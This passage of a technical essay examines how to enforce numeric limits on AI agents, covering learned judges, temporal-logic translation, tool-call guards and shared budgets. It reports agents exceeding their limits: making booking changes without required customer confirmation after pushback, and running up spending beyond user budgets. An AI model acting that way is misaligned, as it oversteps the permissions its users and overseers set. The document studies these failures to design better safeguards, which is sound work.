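On harmless requests, Han's scorer gave a refusal rate of 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, so $b = 0.16$. Meeting a budget of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible, so the multiplier kept climbing and penalised refusals that were already rare. A bias in the other direction can leave the limit with no effect, because the scorer's average is below the budget from the start and the multiplier falls to zero.

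A judge can therefore rank answers very well from safest to most harmful and still enforce the wrong budget. Han showed this by cubing a scorer's probabilities, which lowers them all without changing their order. In all three training runs the multipliers fell to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% with the unaltered scores.

Han had another language model label only a few hundred answers, then used the labels to convert the scorer's raw probabilities into realistic rates, which reduced the bias to about 0.01. On 1,037 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the model trained with the corrected scorer gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time. The rate was 7.6% with the uncorrected scorer and 8.9% with standard training and no budget, so correcting the scorer reduced harmful answers more than adding the budget had.

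The correction has to account for how the agent changes during training. The scorer's bias on harmful answers was a large underestimate early on, but almost zero over the whole run. Han therefore took the labelled answers from throughout a training run, since a correction based only on the untrained model's answers would have become inaccurate as the model learned.

This works well for a budget on a rate, but less well for "at most twice". A person who checked 200 of the answers judged 11.2% of them harmful, after adjusting for how Han had chosen the sample, and the labelling model's figure was 9.9%. The model caught only 72% of the answers the person considered harmful, but its false alarms made up for most of its misses. Errors can cancel this way across a thousand answers, but when the limit is two steps on lava in a single episode, a false alarm in another episode does not make up for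 a missed step.

A designer can make any single episode less likely to exceed the limit by leaving a margin. With a judge that misses 30% of lava steps, stopping the agent at the first report instead of the second lowers the chance of exceeding two steps from 51% to 9%. However, the agent then gets only one of its two permitted steps in 70% of episodes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) leaves a similar margin for limits on averages. It trains a language model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a statistical safety test on the trained model.

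### Where a judge is worth its errors

Ordinary code can count lava steps or web searches exactly, so there is little reason to accept a judge that misses even 2% of them. The case for a judge is much stronger when code cannot recognise the event, such as an answer that helps someone do harm. A judge may also help when examples of violations are scarce. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model to build a cost function from written descriptions of unsafe states when the training data contain almost no violations.

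Even then, the judge does not have to count. For a limit such as "don't interrupt the customer more than once", the judge could decide whether each remark was an interruption, and an external counter could keep the total. The judge could still misclassify remarks, but it would no longer risk miscounting the interruptions it recognized. The budget would be explicit again, so somebody would have to extract the "once" from the sentence.

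"Don't interrupt the customer too often" contains no number to extract. A judge that processes whole conversations could still answer yes or no without stating a budget, though its answers would imply one. Someone could find that budget by giving the judge conversations with one interruption, then two, then three, and noting where its answer changed. The implied budget would be harder to check than a stated one, and it might shift with the length of the conversation or the wording of the limit. Lou and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *From Text to Trajectory* do not report tests of this kind with vague quantity words.

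## The case for translating the limit into a formula or program

A language model can also translate the limit once, before the agent starts, and leave the counting to ordinary code. For "contact outside experts at most twice", the translation could be a one-line rule that runs before each call to the contact tool, refuses the call if the count is already two, and otherwise adds one to the count. The speaker can see the event, the number and the boundary in that line. Because no trained model does the counting, the count can't come out as 1.9 or miss one call in fifty.

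Much of the research that takes this approach translates limits into temporal logic rather than into a program. A program can count, but a planner can search for a route that satisfies a formula, or show that none exists. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) told a robot to go to a brown desk exactly once and also at least twice. The planner found that no route could do both, and the robot correctly abandoned the task. A comparison system, in which a language model wrote Python code to steer the robot, misinterpreted the same command.

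### Writing "at most twice" in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a run as a sequence of moments called a trace. A letter such as $a$ stands for a statement that is true or false at each moment, here "the agent is on lava". The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and four operators deal with time:

- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at the next moment.
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now or at some later moment.
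- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now and at every later moment, so a flat ban on lava is $\mathbf{G}\neg a$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true if $\psi$ becomes true at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every moment until then.

LTL has no symbol for "twice", so the formula has to build the count out of nested copies of $a$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{at least once:}\quad & \mathbf{F}\,a \\
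\text{at least twice:}\quad & \mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,a) \\
\text{at least three times:}\quad & \mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,a))
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is true if the agent is on lava at some moment and, starting from the moment after that, is on lava again. "At most twice" means "not at least three times", so the limit is

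$$\neg\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,a)).$$

The $\mathbf{X}$ is easy to leave out, but without it the limit becomes a total ban on lava. $\mathbf{F}$ includes the present moment, so a single step on lava would satisfy all three copies of $a$ in $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,a))$, and putting ¬ in front of that formula would forbid even one step.

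This formula counts moments on lava, not entries. To count entries, the formula has to require that the agent leaves the lava in between:

$$\neg\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}(\neg a \wedge \mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}(\neg a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,a)))).$$

An agent breaks this version only if it visits lava three times, stepping off between visits. The formula doesn't need $\mathbf{X}$, because $a$ and $\neg a$ cannot both be true at the same moment.

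Both formulas apply to the whole trace. For "twice a day", the formula must also require that no midnight falls between the three steps, which makes it longer and harder to read. A program only has to reset its counter at midnight.

LTL removes the need for HazardWorld's separate interpreters because it can express both budgets and rules about order. "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" becomes $\neg\textit{lava}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{water}$, which also requires the agent to reach water eventually. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement.

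### The counter behind the formula

Software can convert an LTL formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as events happen. If "at most twice" refers to steps on lava, the automaton has four states: no steps, one step, two steps, and limit broken. Each step on lava moves the automaton to the next state, and once it reaches the last one, it stays there.

A limit of $n$ needs $n + 2$ states, one for each count from 0 to $n$ and one for a broken limit. No smaller automaton works. Suppose the limit is two and an engineer merged the states for one step and two steps. One more step would break the limit in the second case but not in the first, yet the merged automaton would produce the same result for both. Counting entries takes $2n + 2$ states, since the automaton must also track whether the agent is already on lava.

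A limit of 300 steps needs 302 states, and its formula contains 301 nested copies of $a$, which are hard to check by eye. A program can enforce the same limit with one whole number. This seems a good reason to use formulas for planning and short programs for large counts.

### Ready-made patterns

Few people could write the formula for "at most twice" unaided. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) provides 22 patterns that an engineer can fill in, based on 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature. One of them, "upper restricted avoidance", sets a maximum number of visits to a place. The patterns could produce 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications from other robotics projects and papers. With such a catalogue, a language model only has to pick the pattern and fill in the place and the number.

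Any mistake in a template affects every limit that uses it. In the catalogue, the templates for "at least" and "at most" contain the same nested expression with the same label $n$, and differ only in the ¬ at the front. But the opposite of "at least three" is "at most two", so an engineer who fills in 3 the same way in both templates will get one of the limits wrong by one.

The catalogue's template for a maximum also counts moments rather than separate visits, so a robot that stood still in a room for four moments would break a limit of three visits. The example runs do not show this difference because the robot always goes somewhere else between visits. Liu and colleagues, who adapted 15 of the patterns for their translator, Lang2LTL, changed the counting patterns to count separate visits.

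### How accurate the translation is

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models translate three sets of English sentences into temporal logic. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula, which software can check. They also built a small translator that runs on a cheap single-board computer. For the errand and rover sentences, the translator answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the sentence bans a place and which one, and fixed code assembles the formula from the answers.

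| Sentences | Number tested | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested rules about colours | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even by the best of these figures, about one command in 36 gets a formula counted as wrong, though some of those formulas may be valid readings of an ambiguous sentence.

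The scores are weak evidence of how well a model would translate budgets. The patterns used for the rover commands, and for all but four of the errands, include flat bans but no limit of once, twice or more. The small translator can output only formulas that its patterns allow, so on errands and rover commands it would get every such limit wrong until an engineer added a pattern for it. The score for the colour rules combines many kinds of formula, so it does not show how well a model would handle a count.

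Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six general-purpose models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work. They chose the requirements to cover "always", "eventually" and "until", and described the logic with the operators $\mathbf{G}$, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{U}$. Formulas that use only these operators cannot count steps, because their truth value is the same whether the agent spends one moment on lava or five in a row.

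Liu and colleagues tested Lang2LTL on 58 commands for a robot in two indoor spaces, some of which included counts, and it translated 52 correctly. The successes include "visit bookshelf at most three times" and "visit counter at most 5 times". The failures include "visit counter at least six times" and "Visit the counter at least 2 times and at most 5 times". They attributed both failures to commands unlike those in the training data. The translator had evidently learned formulas for particular numbers and combinations rather than a general method of counting.

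The comparison system that wrote Python did much worse overall, with acceptable results on only 23 of the 52 commands that Lang2LTL got right, but it succeeded on "at least six times". Going from five visits to six changes one digit in a program but adds another layer to a formula. The Python system also succeeded on the "at most" commands, but this is weak evidence because a robot that visits the bookshelf once obeys a limit of three whether or not its program contains the number.

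The language models in this test are several generations old. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) uses many of the same commands, including the one about six visits to the counter. A current model would probably translate "at most three times" correctly if its prompt included the template, but the 2026 accuracy figures do not establish that. They also do not show which template it would choose when the sentence could mean either steps or entries.

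### From written rules to blocked actions

For software agents, the events are mostly tool calls, which a program can recognise exactly. Several systems now check these calls against rules. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) lists AgentSpec, whose rules each combine a trigger, a condition and a response; Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges; and monitors that compile temporal logic into automata.

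Concordat is a Python library. An engineer marks each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the state that comes next. At each turn, the library shows the model only the tools allowed in the current state, and it rejects any other call before the tool's code runs. A limit of two expert contacts becomes three states, for zero, one and two contacts, and the contact tool is unavailable in the last. The automaton's fourth state, for a broken limit, is unnecessary because the agent cannot reach it.

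Sikaroudi tested the library on a permission rule rather than a budget. In 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the agent had to get an explicit "yes" from a simulated customer before changing a booking. Sikaroudi told the customers to push back once, with lines such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks on GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs on Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none, and the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant for either model.

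The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Sikaroudi used the same test to block changes and to count violations. The test translates the airline's written rule into code by looking for an explicit yes, such as "yes", "yep" or "yeah", in the customer's latest message. This translation has errors of its own. Sikaroudi read the messages before 49 changes that the test had flagged as unconfirmed. In two of them, about 4%, the flag was disputable because the customer had said "go ahead", which many people would accept as permission. Reading only the flagged changes could not reveal the opposite error, in which the test accepts "yes, but not that one" as a yes.

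Blocking an action also affects what the agent does next. In an early run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. In 13 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, only the ordinary agent completed the task. In 11 of those, the Concordat agent handed the customer over to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again. A robot or research assistant that has used up its budget would probably need similar instructions for continuing without the blocked action.

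Concordat also will not build an agent if any state has no path to an ending. This check would catch a software agent left with no legal move, like an agent stranded on lava, as long as the engineer had included that situation as a state.

### Checking before the action, and sharing a budget

An external counter can check the budget before or after an action, but checking afterwards can let the agent exceed it. For example, if the counter records emails to experts only after they are sent, and stops the agent when the count exceeds two, a third expert will already have received one. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found the same problem with spending limits. Tools that added up an agent's spending after each language model call let one call push it over the budget and refused only the next one.

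Spending limits are hard to check before a call because nobody knows what the call will cost until it ends. Khan's library sets aside a cautious estimate before each call, by default four to six times the actual cost, and refuses the call if the budget cannot cover the estimate. Limits on the number of events are easier to check beforehand because each event counts as exactly 1.

The counter must also measure the quantity being limited. Khan tested limits on the number of rounds an agent may take, which people sometimes use in place of spending limits. With one provider's model, an agent under such a limit spent more than ten times its dollar budget, even though the counter tracked rounds correctly.

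Sub-agents working in parallel can exceed a limit even if each one checks it before acting. Suppose one expert contact is left and two sub-agents want to use it. Both read the counter, see one contact left, and send an email before either updates the counter. Each check was correct when it was made, but the team has gone over by one. Khan reproduced this race with sub-agents that shared a spending budget, and they exceeded it in all 30 runs. Three more careful designs were also run 30 times each and never exceeded it. One was an ordinary Python counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and update it.

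The other solution is to divide the budget in advance. When a Concordat agent hands work to a sub-agent, the library subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's, so the two cannot spend the same unit. Even this simple subtraction had a bug in version 0.0.3, which accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a sub-agent an allowance of −5 would have gained 5. The next version fixed it.

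Dividing a small budget can waste it. If three sub-agents divide two expert contacts, one gets none, even if the others never use theirs. A shared counter with a lock avoids this by giving each contact to whichever sub-agent asks first. Khan's library divides budgets but also lets a program merge what is left. It is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses the same one twice, so a programmer cannot create the race by accident. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well, never exceeding the budget in 30 runs.

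### Sixty-three overruns

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases, dating from 2023 to 2026, in which agents ran up costs that their users had not intended. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. The cases come from open-source agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Khan picked projects with at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) that had either a budget setting or a report about runaway costs, and searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria. The 47 that were not confirmed overruns were mostly requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing.

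Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| Spending is missing from the records or hard to see | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget | 12 |
| Work passes to several sub-agents | 11 |
| The software silently drops a setting meant for the model's provider | 6 |
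| Images and other media inflate the cost | 6 |

These categories are rough. When a second person sorted the same reports, the agreement score between the two sorters was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more closely, at 0.84, on whether a report described a fault, a feature request or something else.

The catalogue shows that the same failures recur in independently built projects, but it cannot show how common overruns are. It is a convenience sample, and Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems. It also leaves out commercial products whose fault reports are private. As a partial check, Khan looked through 20 popular projects chosen without the cost-related search terms and found relevant reports in 12, though only one person classified the reports.

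All of these budgets were for money or for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Users notice these overruns because they get a bill. If an agent emailed five experts when its user had allowed two, the extra emails would not show up on a bill, so overruns of that kind may be harder to find even if they are just as frequent.

### When the translation is wrong

A counter enforces a mistranslated limit as strictly as a correct one. If a model turns "Touch water fewer than once" into a limit of one instead of zero, the counter will permit one touch in every episode, while a learned judge that makes mistakes will at least get some episodes right. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, warns that there are "no safeguards", because software applies the formula whether or not it describes what the user wanted.

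Defenders of translation can reply that the mistake is in one short text, which someone can check before the agent acts. How well this works depends on what that person sees. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of formulas in a related logic and asked whether the formulas would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. Average accuracy was 45%. People tended to approve the formulas, which made them more accurate on the correct ones but less accurate on the incorrect ones. Showing the speaker a formula of nested $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{F}$ operators is therefore a poor safeguard.

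A translation read back in English should be easier to follow. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built *nl2spec*, a tool that links each part of the formula to the words it came from, so that a user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. Of 36 difficult sentences, the tool translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after corrections. However, the study's five expert participants supplied the sentences, and the researchers made the corrections knowing what each sentence was supposed to mean. The result shows that corrections work once someone has noticed a mistake, but not that ordinary users would notice it.

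One of the five sentences they could not fix, "not a holds at most two timestamps", contains a count. The formula printed as its correct translation is $\neg\mathbf{G}\neg(a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,a)$. This is true whenever $a$ holds twice in a row anywhere, however often "not a" occurs, so it does not limit anything to two. If the expert wrote this formula, even specialists can get "at most two" wrong.

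A read-back also has to come from the formula alone. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain its formula as it produced it, but a model given "at most twice" can repeat those words even if its formula permits three. Schön and colleagues used a stricter check on some of their training data. One call to a language model reworded a sentence, and a separate call, without access to the original, translated the new sentence into a formula. They kept the reworded sentence only if its formula matched the original formula, which happened for 7,488 of 7,780 sentences. The same check could test a read-back, but it would miss any assumption that both calls share, such as that "twice" counts steps.

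The speaker can avoid formulas and read-backs altogether by judging a few short runs. For a limit of $n$, the obvious runs to show have $n - 1$, $n$ and $n + 1$ events. Suppose the speaker meant at most two steps on lava. The table compares that meaning with four mistranslations:

| What the agent does | At most two steps | Exactly two steps | At most one step | At most three steps | At most two entries |
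|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one step on lava | allowed | violation | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Takes two steps, with grass between | allowed | allowed | violation | allowed | allowed |
| Takes three steps, with grass between each | violation | violation | violation | allowed | violation |
| Crosses a strip three squares wide | violation | violation | violation | allowed | allowed |

The runs with two and three steps show whether the number is off by one in either direction. The run with one step is needed to detect a translation that requires exactly two. Only the fourth run, in which the agent stays on lava for several squares, shows that the formula counts entries. Similar runs could test other choices, for instance with two steps before midnight and one after.

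An engineer can check whether a set of runs is good enough by deliberately planting mistakes in the translation, as in the table. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, applied this method to 46 chip designs from a widely used benchmark, planting faults in them and running the tests that came with them. For 72% of the designs, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and for three designs they caught none.

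Neither Siu and colleagues nor Cosler and colleagues tested whether people can spot a wrong limit from short runs. There is some reason to expect people to do better with runs than with formulas, since each question is about one concrete event. The speaker can also answer "allowed" or "not allowed" before seeing the system's answer, so they can't just approve it out of habit.

To turn "contact outside experts only rarely" into a formula, the translator has to choose a number that the speaker never gave. Reading the limit back, for example as "at most three times a week", lets the speaker see that choice and object to it, though they may have no better number to offer.

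## The case for keeping the uncertainty or asking the speaker

For a phrase such as "only rarely", some researchers would keep several candidate budgets, each with a probability, or ask the speaker, rather than pick a single number. Drug regulators, by contrast, have published definitions of words such as "rare".

### A cut-off that moves with expectations

A man with "many children" probably has between four and seven, while a professional basketball team that scored "many points" probably scored at least 100. Schöller and Franke (2015), in *Semantic values as latent parameters*, use these examples to introduce a threshold account, in which a vague word sets a cut-off and the cut-off depends on what people expect. The psychologist Herbert Clark suggested in 1991 that "few" means about the 25th percentile of the amounts that seem possible in the situation, with a range from the 10th to the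 40th. Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp later turned this into a formula. "Few" covers every number up to

$$x = \max\{\,n : P(N \le n) < \theta\,\},$$

where $N$ is the number of events one would expect in such a case. The share $\theta$ belongs to the meaning of the word and stays the same everywhere, while the probabilities $P$ change with the context.

Suppose a manager expects an assistant to contact about four experts a week, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The chance of two or fewer contacts is 24%, and the chance of three or fewer is 43%. With $\theta = 0.25$, "few" therefore means at most two. For a manager who expects about 20 contacts a week, the same $\theta$ gives a cut-off of 16. Across Clark's whole range of $\theta$, the cut-off moves only from 1 to 2 for the manager who expects four, and from 13 to 18 for the manager who expects 20.

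If this account is right, a model that processes only the sentence lacks most of the information it needs. It is also unclear which expectation applies to an AI agent. The manager may be thinking of a human assistant, who would write four emails in a week, or of other AI agents, which might send hundreds.

Schöller and Franke tested whether one value of $\theta$ works everywhere, using 15 everyday contexts such as burgers eaten in a month. They asked 80 people how likely various amounts were, 350 people whether "few" or "many" described an amount well, and 60 people what amount a speaker probably meant. No single value fitted all 15 contexts for either word. For "few", a value between 0.001 and 0.006 was compatible with the answers in 13 of them.

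That is far below Clark's 25th percentile. Under a literal reading, the manager who expects four contacts could not call any number "few", because even a week with no contacts has a probability of 1.8%.

Cigarettes were one of the contexts that did not fit. Most people accepted "few" only for the lowest amount and "many" for all the others, and Schöller and Franke suspect that disapproval of smoking influenced the answers. Disapproval could easily influence quantity words in limits too, since people tend to limit things they would rather an agent didn't do. The cut-off would then depend on how much the speaker will tolerate as well as how much they expect.

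### A listener who infers the cut-off

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model in which the listener does not know a word's cut-off and infers it from the speaker's choice to use that word. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the model's equations and tests it on adjectives such as "long". The model also works for "rarely".

Suppose a manager says that the last assistant contacted experts "only rarely". The listener knows neither the number of contacts per week, $n$, nor the largest number that the manager would call rare, $x$. After hearing the word $u$, the listener's beliefs about both are

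$$P(n, x \mid u) \;\propto\; P_S(u \mid n, x)\,P(n)\,P(x).$$

Here $P(n)$ is what the listener already believes about how many contacts assistants make, and $P(x)$ treats every cut-off as equally likely. $P_S$ is the chance that a manager with cut-off $x$ would use the word to describe an assistant who made $n$ contacts. This chance is higher when the word tells the listener more and lower when it takes more effort to say.

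Let the listener believe that 10% of assistants make no contacts in a week, 20% make one, 40% two, 20% three and 10% four. Write $F(x)$ for the share who make at most $x$, which is the share that "rarely" would fit. If the only alternative to saying the word is silence, then wherever the word fits,

$$P_S = \frac{1}{1 + \big(e^{C} F(x)\big)^{\lambda}},$$

where $C$ is the effort of speaking and $\lambda$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the better option. With $\lambda = 4$ and $e^C = 2$, the results are:

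| Largest number that counts as "rarely" | Share of assistants the word fits | Chance of using the word where it fits | Listener's probability for this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 99.8% | 15% |
| 1 | 30% | 89% | 41% |
| 2 | 70% | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 4 | 100% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. A cut-off of 0 is unlikely because the word would seldom be true, and a cut-off of 4 is unlikely because the word would be true of everyone and so give the listener no information. A cut-off of 1 is the most likely, but the listener still gives it less than a 50% chance.

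This last column gives a probability for every candidate budget, so a system that keeps its uncertainty could use it. But these probabilities depend on settings that nobody can observe directly. If speaking takes no effort ($C = 0$), the most likely cut-off becomes 2, with a probability of 28%. Xiang and colleagues note that no theory fully predicts the value of this setting, so researchers estimate it from data.

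Xiang and colleagues' experiments are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the model to set budgets. It predicted what people learned from a sentence better than it predicted when they would judge the sentence true, mainly because it got the cut-offs wrong. Someone told that a pole is long mostly wants a rough idea of its length, which the model can supply, but an agent told to do something "rarely" needs the cut-off. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding conventions about where cut-offs lie, which might help with a word like "empty" but less with "long", whose scale has no natural end point.

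### Several readings from one sentence

An easier way to get candidate budgets is to ask a language model to translate the same sentence many times. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) used a model trained on code to turn sentences about objects on a table into short program conditions. It translated "only a few" as "≤ 3" without being given a definition or example of the phrase. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, it sometimes translated "most" as more than half and sometimes as more than 80%.

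These were illustrations with an early model, and Wong and colleagues do not report how often each reading came up. Later tests give reasons for caution about such readings. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often use different cut-offs from people for words such as "most", and *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found that the starting situation affected a model's chosen number far more than the vague word did.

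The spread of a model's answers also isn't a direct measure of what speakers mean, because raising the temperature widens it and lowering the temperature makes the answers nearly identical, even though the speaker's meaning hasn't changed. To use the answers as probabilities, an engineer would have to compare them with what a group of speakers say they meant and choose the temperature that fits best.

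*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets several readings of a sentence from its grammar. The system keeps up to 40 parses, turns each into a formula, merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores. For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", it returns one formula that forbids A only on the way to C, with a probability of 0.68, and another that forbids A altogether, with a probability of 0.32. A robot that followed the more probable formula could drive through A to reach B, which half the people who gave this command might consider a violation.

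The researchers tested 12 sentences. Seven had one reading, and the system returned one formula for each. The other five had two to five readings each, 14 in all, and the system found every one. ChatGPT, prompted to list the possible formulas, found 11. The test was small, and the researchers chose the sentences to suit the method and decided which readings were correct.

All the ambiguity in these sentences concerns what a phrase applies to. Budgets can be ambiguous in the same way. "Email experts and search the web at most twice" could limit only the searches, limit each activity to two, or allow two actions in total. But the method cannot supply a missing number, and Fushimi and colleagues leave sentences that lack explicit times to future work. The probabilities also come from the parser's scores for sentence structure. One reading of a two-step command received a probability of 0.99,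 but no one has checked whether 99 in 100 speakers would mean that.

### Choosing one budget from several

An agent must eventually act, so a system with several candidate budgets needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the intended limit $H$ is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A network trained on squared error would predict the average, 2. That is a sensible choice if setting the budget one too high does as much harm as setting it one too low.

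Now suppose each unit above the intended limit is nine times as bad as each unit below it. Counting one forgone contact as a loss of 1, and assuming the agent uses its whole budget, the expected losses are:

| Budget | Loss from allowing too many | Loss from allowing too few | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

The best budget is 1, even though the speaker probably meant 2. A budget of 2 is no better than a total ban.

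The general rule follows from asking whether to raise a budget $h$ by one. Let $a$ be the loss for each unit too many and $b$ the loss for each unit too few. The extra unit saves $b$ if the speaker meant more than $h$, and costs $a$ otherwise. Raising the budget is worthwhile as long as

$$b\,P(H > h) > a\,P(H \le h), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad P(H \le h) < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The best budget is therefore the smallest $h$ for which $P(H \le h)$ is at least $b/(a+b)$, which is the $b/(a+b)$ quantile of $H$. With $a = 9$ and $b = 1$ this is the 0.1 quantile, and since $P(H \le 1) = 0.2$, the best budget is 1. The choice is not very sensitive to the figure of nine, because a budget of 1 is best whenever an excess is more than four times as bad as a shortfall.

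The rule would also improve a trained predictor like the one in Yang and colleagues' system. An engineer could replace squared error with a loss that penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, and the network would learn to predict the 0.1 quantile. The safety margin would then come from a stated judgment about harm rather than from rounding down.

The rule's answer depends on the least likely candidates, for which the listener model, the parser and the sampled translations are all least trustworthy. In the table for "rarely", a cut-off of 0 has a probability of 15%, so the 0.1 quantile is 0 and the rule turns "rarely" into "never". Hardly anyone who wanted a total ban would say "rarely", and ruling out 0 for that reason raises the best budget to 1. Sampling can also miss unlikely readings altogether. If a model gives a strict reading 10% of the time,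 there is a 35% chance that ten translations will all miss it.

### When a question is worth asking

Cautious budgets can rule out actions the speaker would have allowed. In the example, 80% of the time a budget of 1 is stricter than the speaker intended. Asking the speaker can prevent this, but it takes up their time.

Let $L$ be the expected loss from the best budget the system could choose on its own. A clear answer reduces this loss to zero. If the speaker has a probability $p$ of being unable to answer, and the question costs $q$, asking is worthwhile when

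$$(1 - p)\,L > q .$$

In the example, $L$ is 1.0, so asking a speaker who certainly knows the answer is worthwhile if the question bothers them less than losing one permitted contact would. If the speaker has an even chance of knowing, the question must bother them less than half as much as losing that contact would. When an excess and a shortfall are equally bad, the best budget is 2 and $L$ is 0.4, so asking is less valuable. When every candidate budget is the same, $L$ is zero and there is no reason to ask.

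Asking the speaker is more valuable when a limit applies repeatedly. If it applies every week for a year, a wrong budget causes harm 52 times, while the speaker has to answer only once.

The agent can also wait to ask until it needs a second contact. All three candidates permit one contact, so it can email its first expert without asking. If it never needs a second, the speaker never has to answer. If it does, going ahead has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ and giving up the contact has an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent should ask if the expected loss from asking is below 0.8. The question is also easier by then, because "May I contact a second expert this week?" needs only a yes or a no, and people can judge one concrete case even if they have no general number in mind. However, the speaker may be asleep or in a meeting when the agent needs the answer, and then the agent has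 to wait or do without it.

### Whether models notice that a limit is vague

A system can ask only if it notices that something is missing. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a written requirement for missing information, asks the user about it, rewrites the requirement and checks again. It then looks for ambiguous phrases before translating the result into signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed.

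To create test sentences for the detector, the researchers had GPT-4o remove details from precise requirements, for example by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high". Five general models, given definitions and three examples, caught 55% to 70% of the vague requirements. Three computer science students with brief training caught 80%, and a small model the researchers had trained for the task caught 92%.

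The general models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind current ones, so newer models may well do better. But the researchers had told the models they tested to look for vagueness. An agent in the middle of a task has no such instruction and may pick a number and carry on. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would stop and ask.

Between 31% and 42% of the general models' alarms were false. In use, many of these would lead to needless questions, and asking questions can make the final translation worse. Fang and colleagues conclude that models translate better when they can ask, but their results support this on only one of their two benchmarks. All five general models improved by about 4 to 6 percentage points on that benchmark and got worse by about 1 to 3 points on the other.

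The complete system scored 67% and 71% on the two benchmarks, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system, which was also trained on them but asked no questions. Where a requirement lacked a number, human judges accepted at least 95% of the complete system's final formulas, but no more than 77% of those from any general model that asked questions. Identifying what information is missing and asking about it specifically seems to matter more than just asking questions.

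However, the people who answered the questions were specialists with at least three years' experience writing such formulas, and the researchers had given them the requirements. The study does not show whether an ordinary person who says "rarely" could give a number, or would give the same one a week later.

It also does not settle the objection that questions tire people. A user who gets ten questions a day may start saying yes to all of them, as participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve formulas they had not understood. The cost $q$ would then rise with every question while the answers became less informative. Sikaroudi's test of an airline agent that had to ask before each change cannot show this effect, because simulated customers do not get tired. An agent that may ask questions probably needs a budget for questions too.

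### Agreeing on a definition in advance

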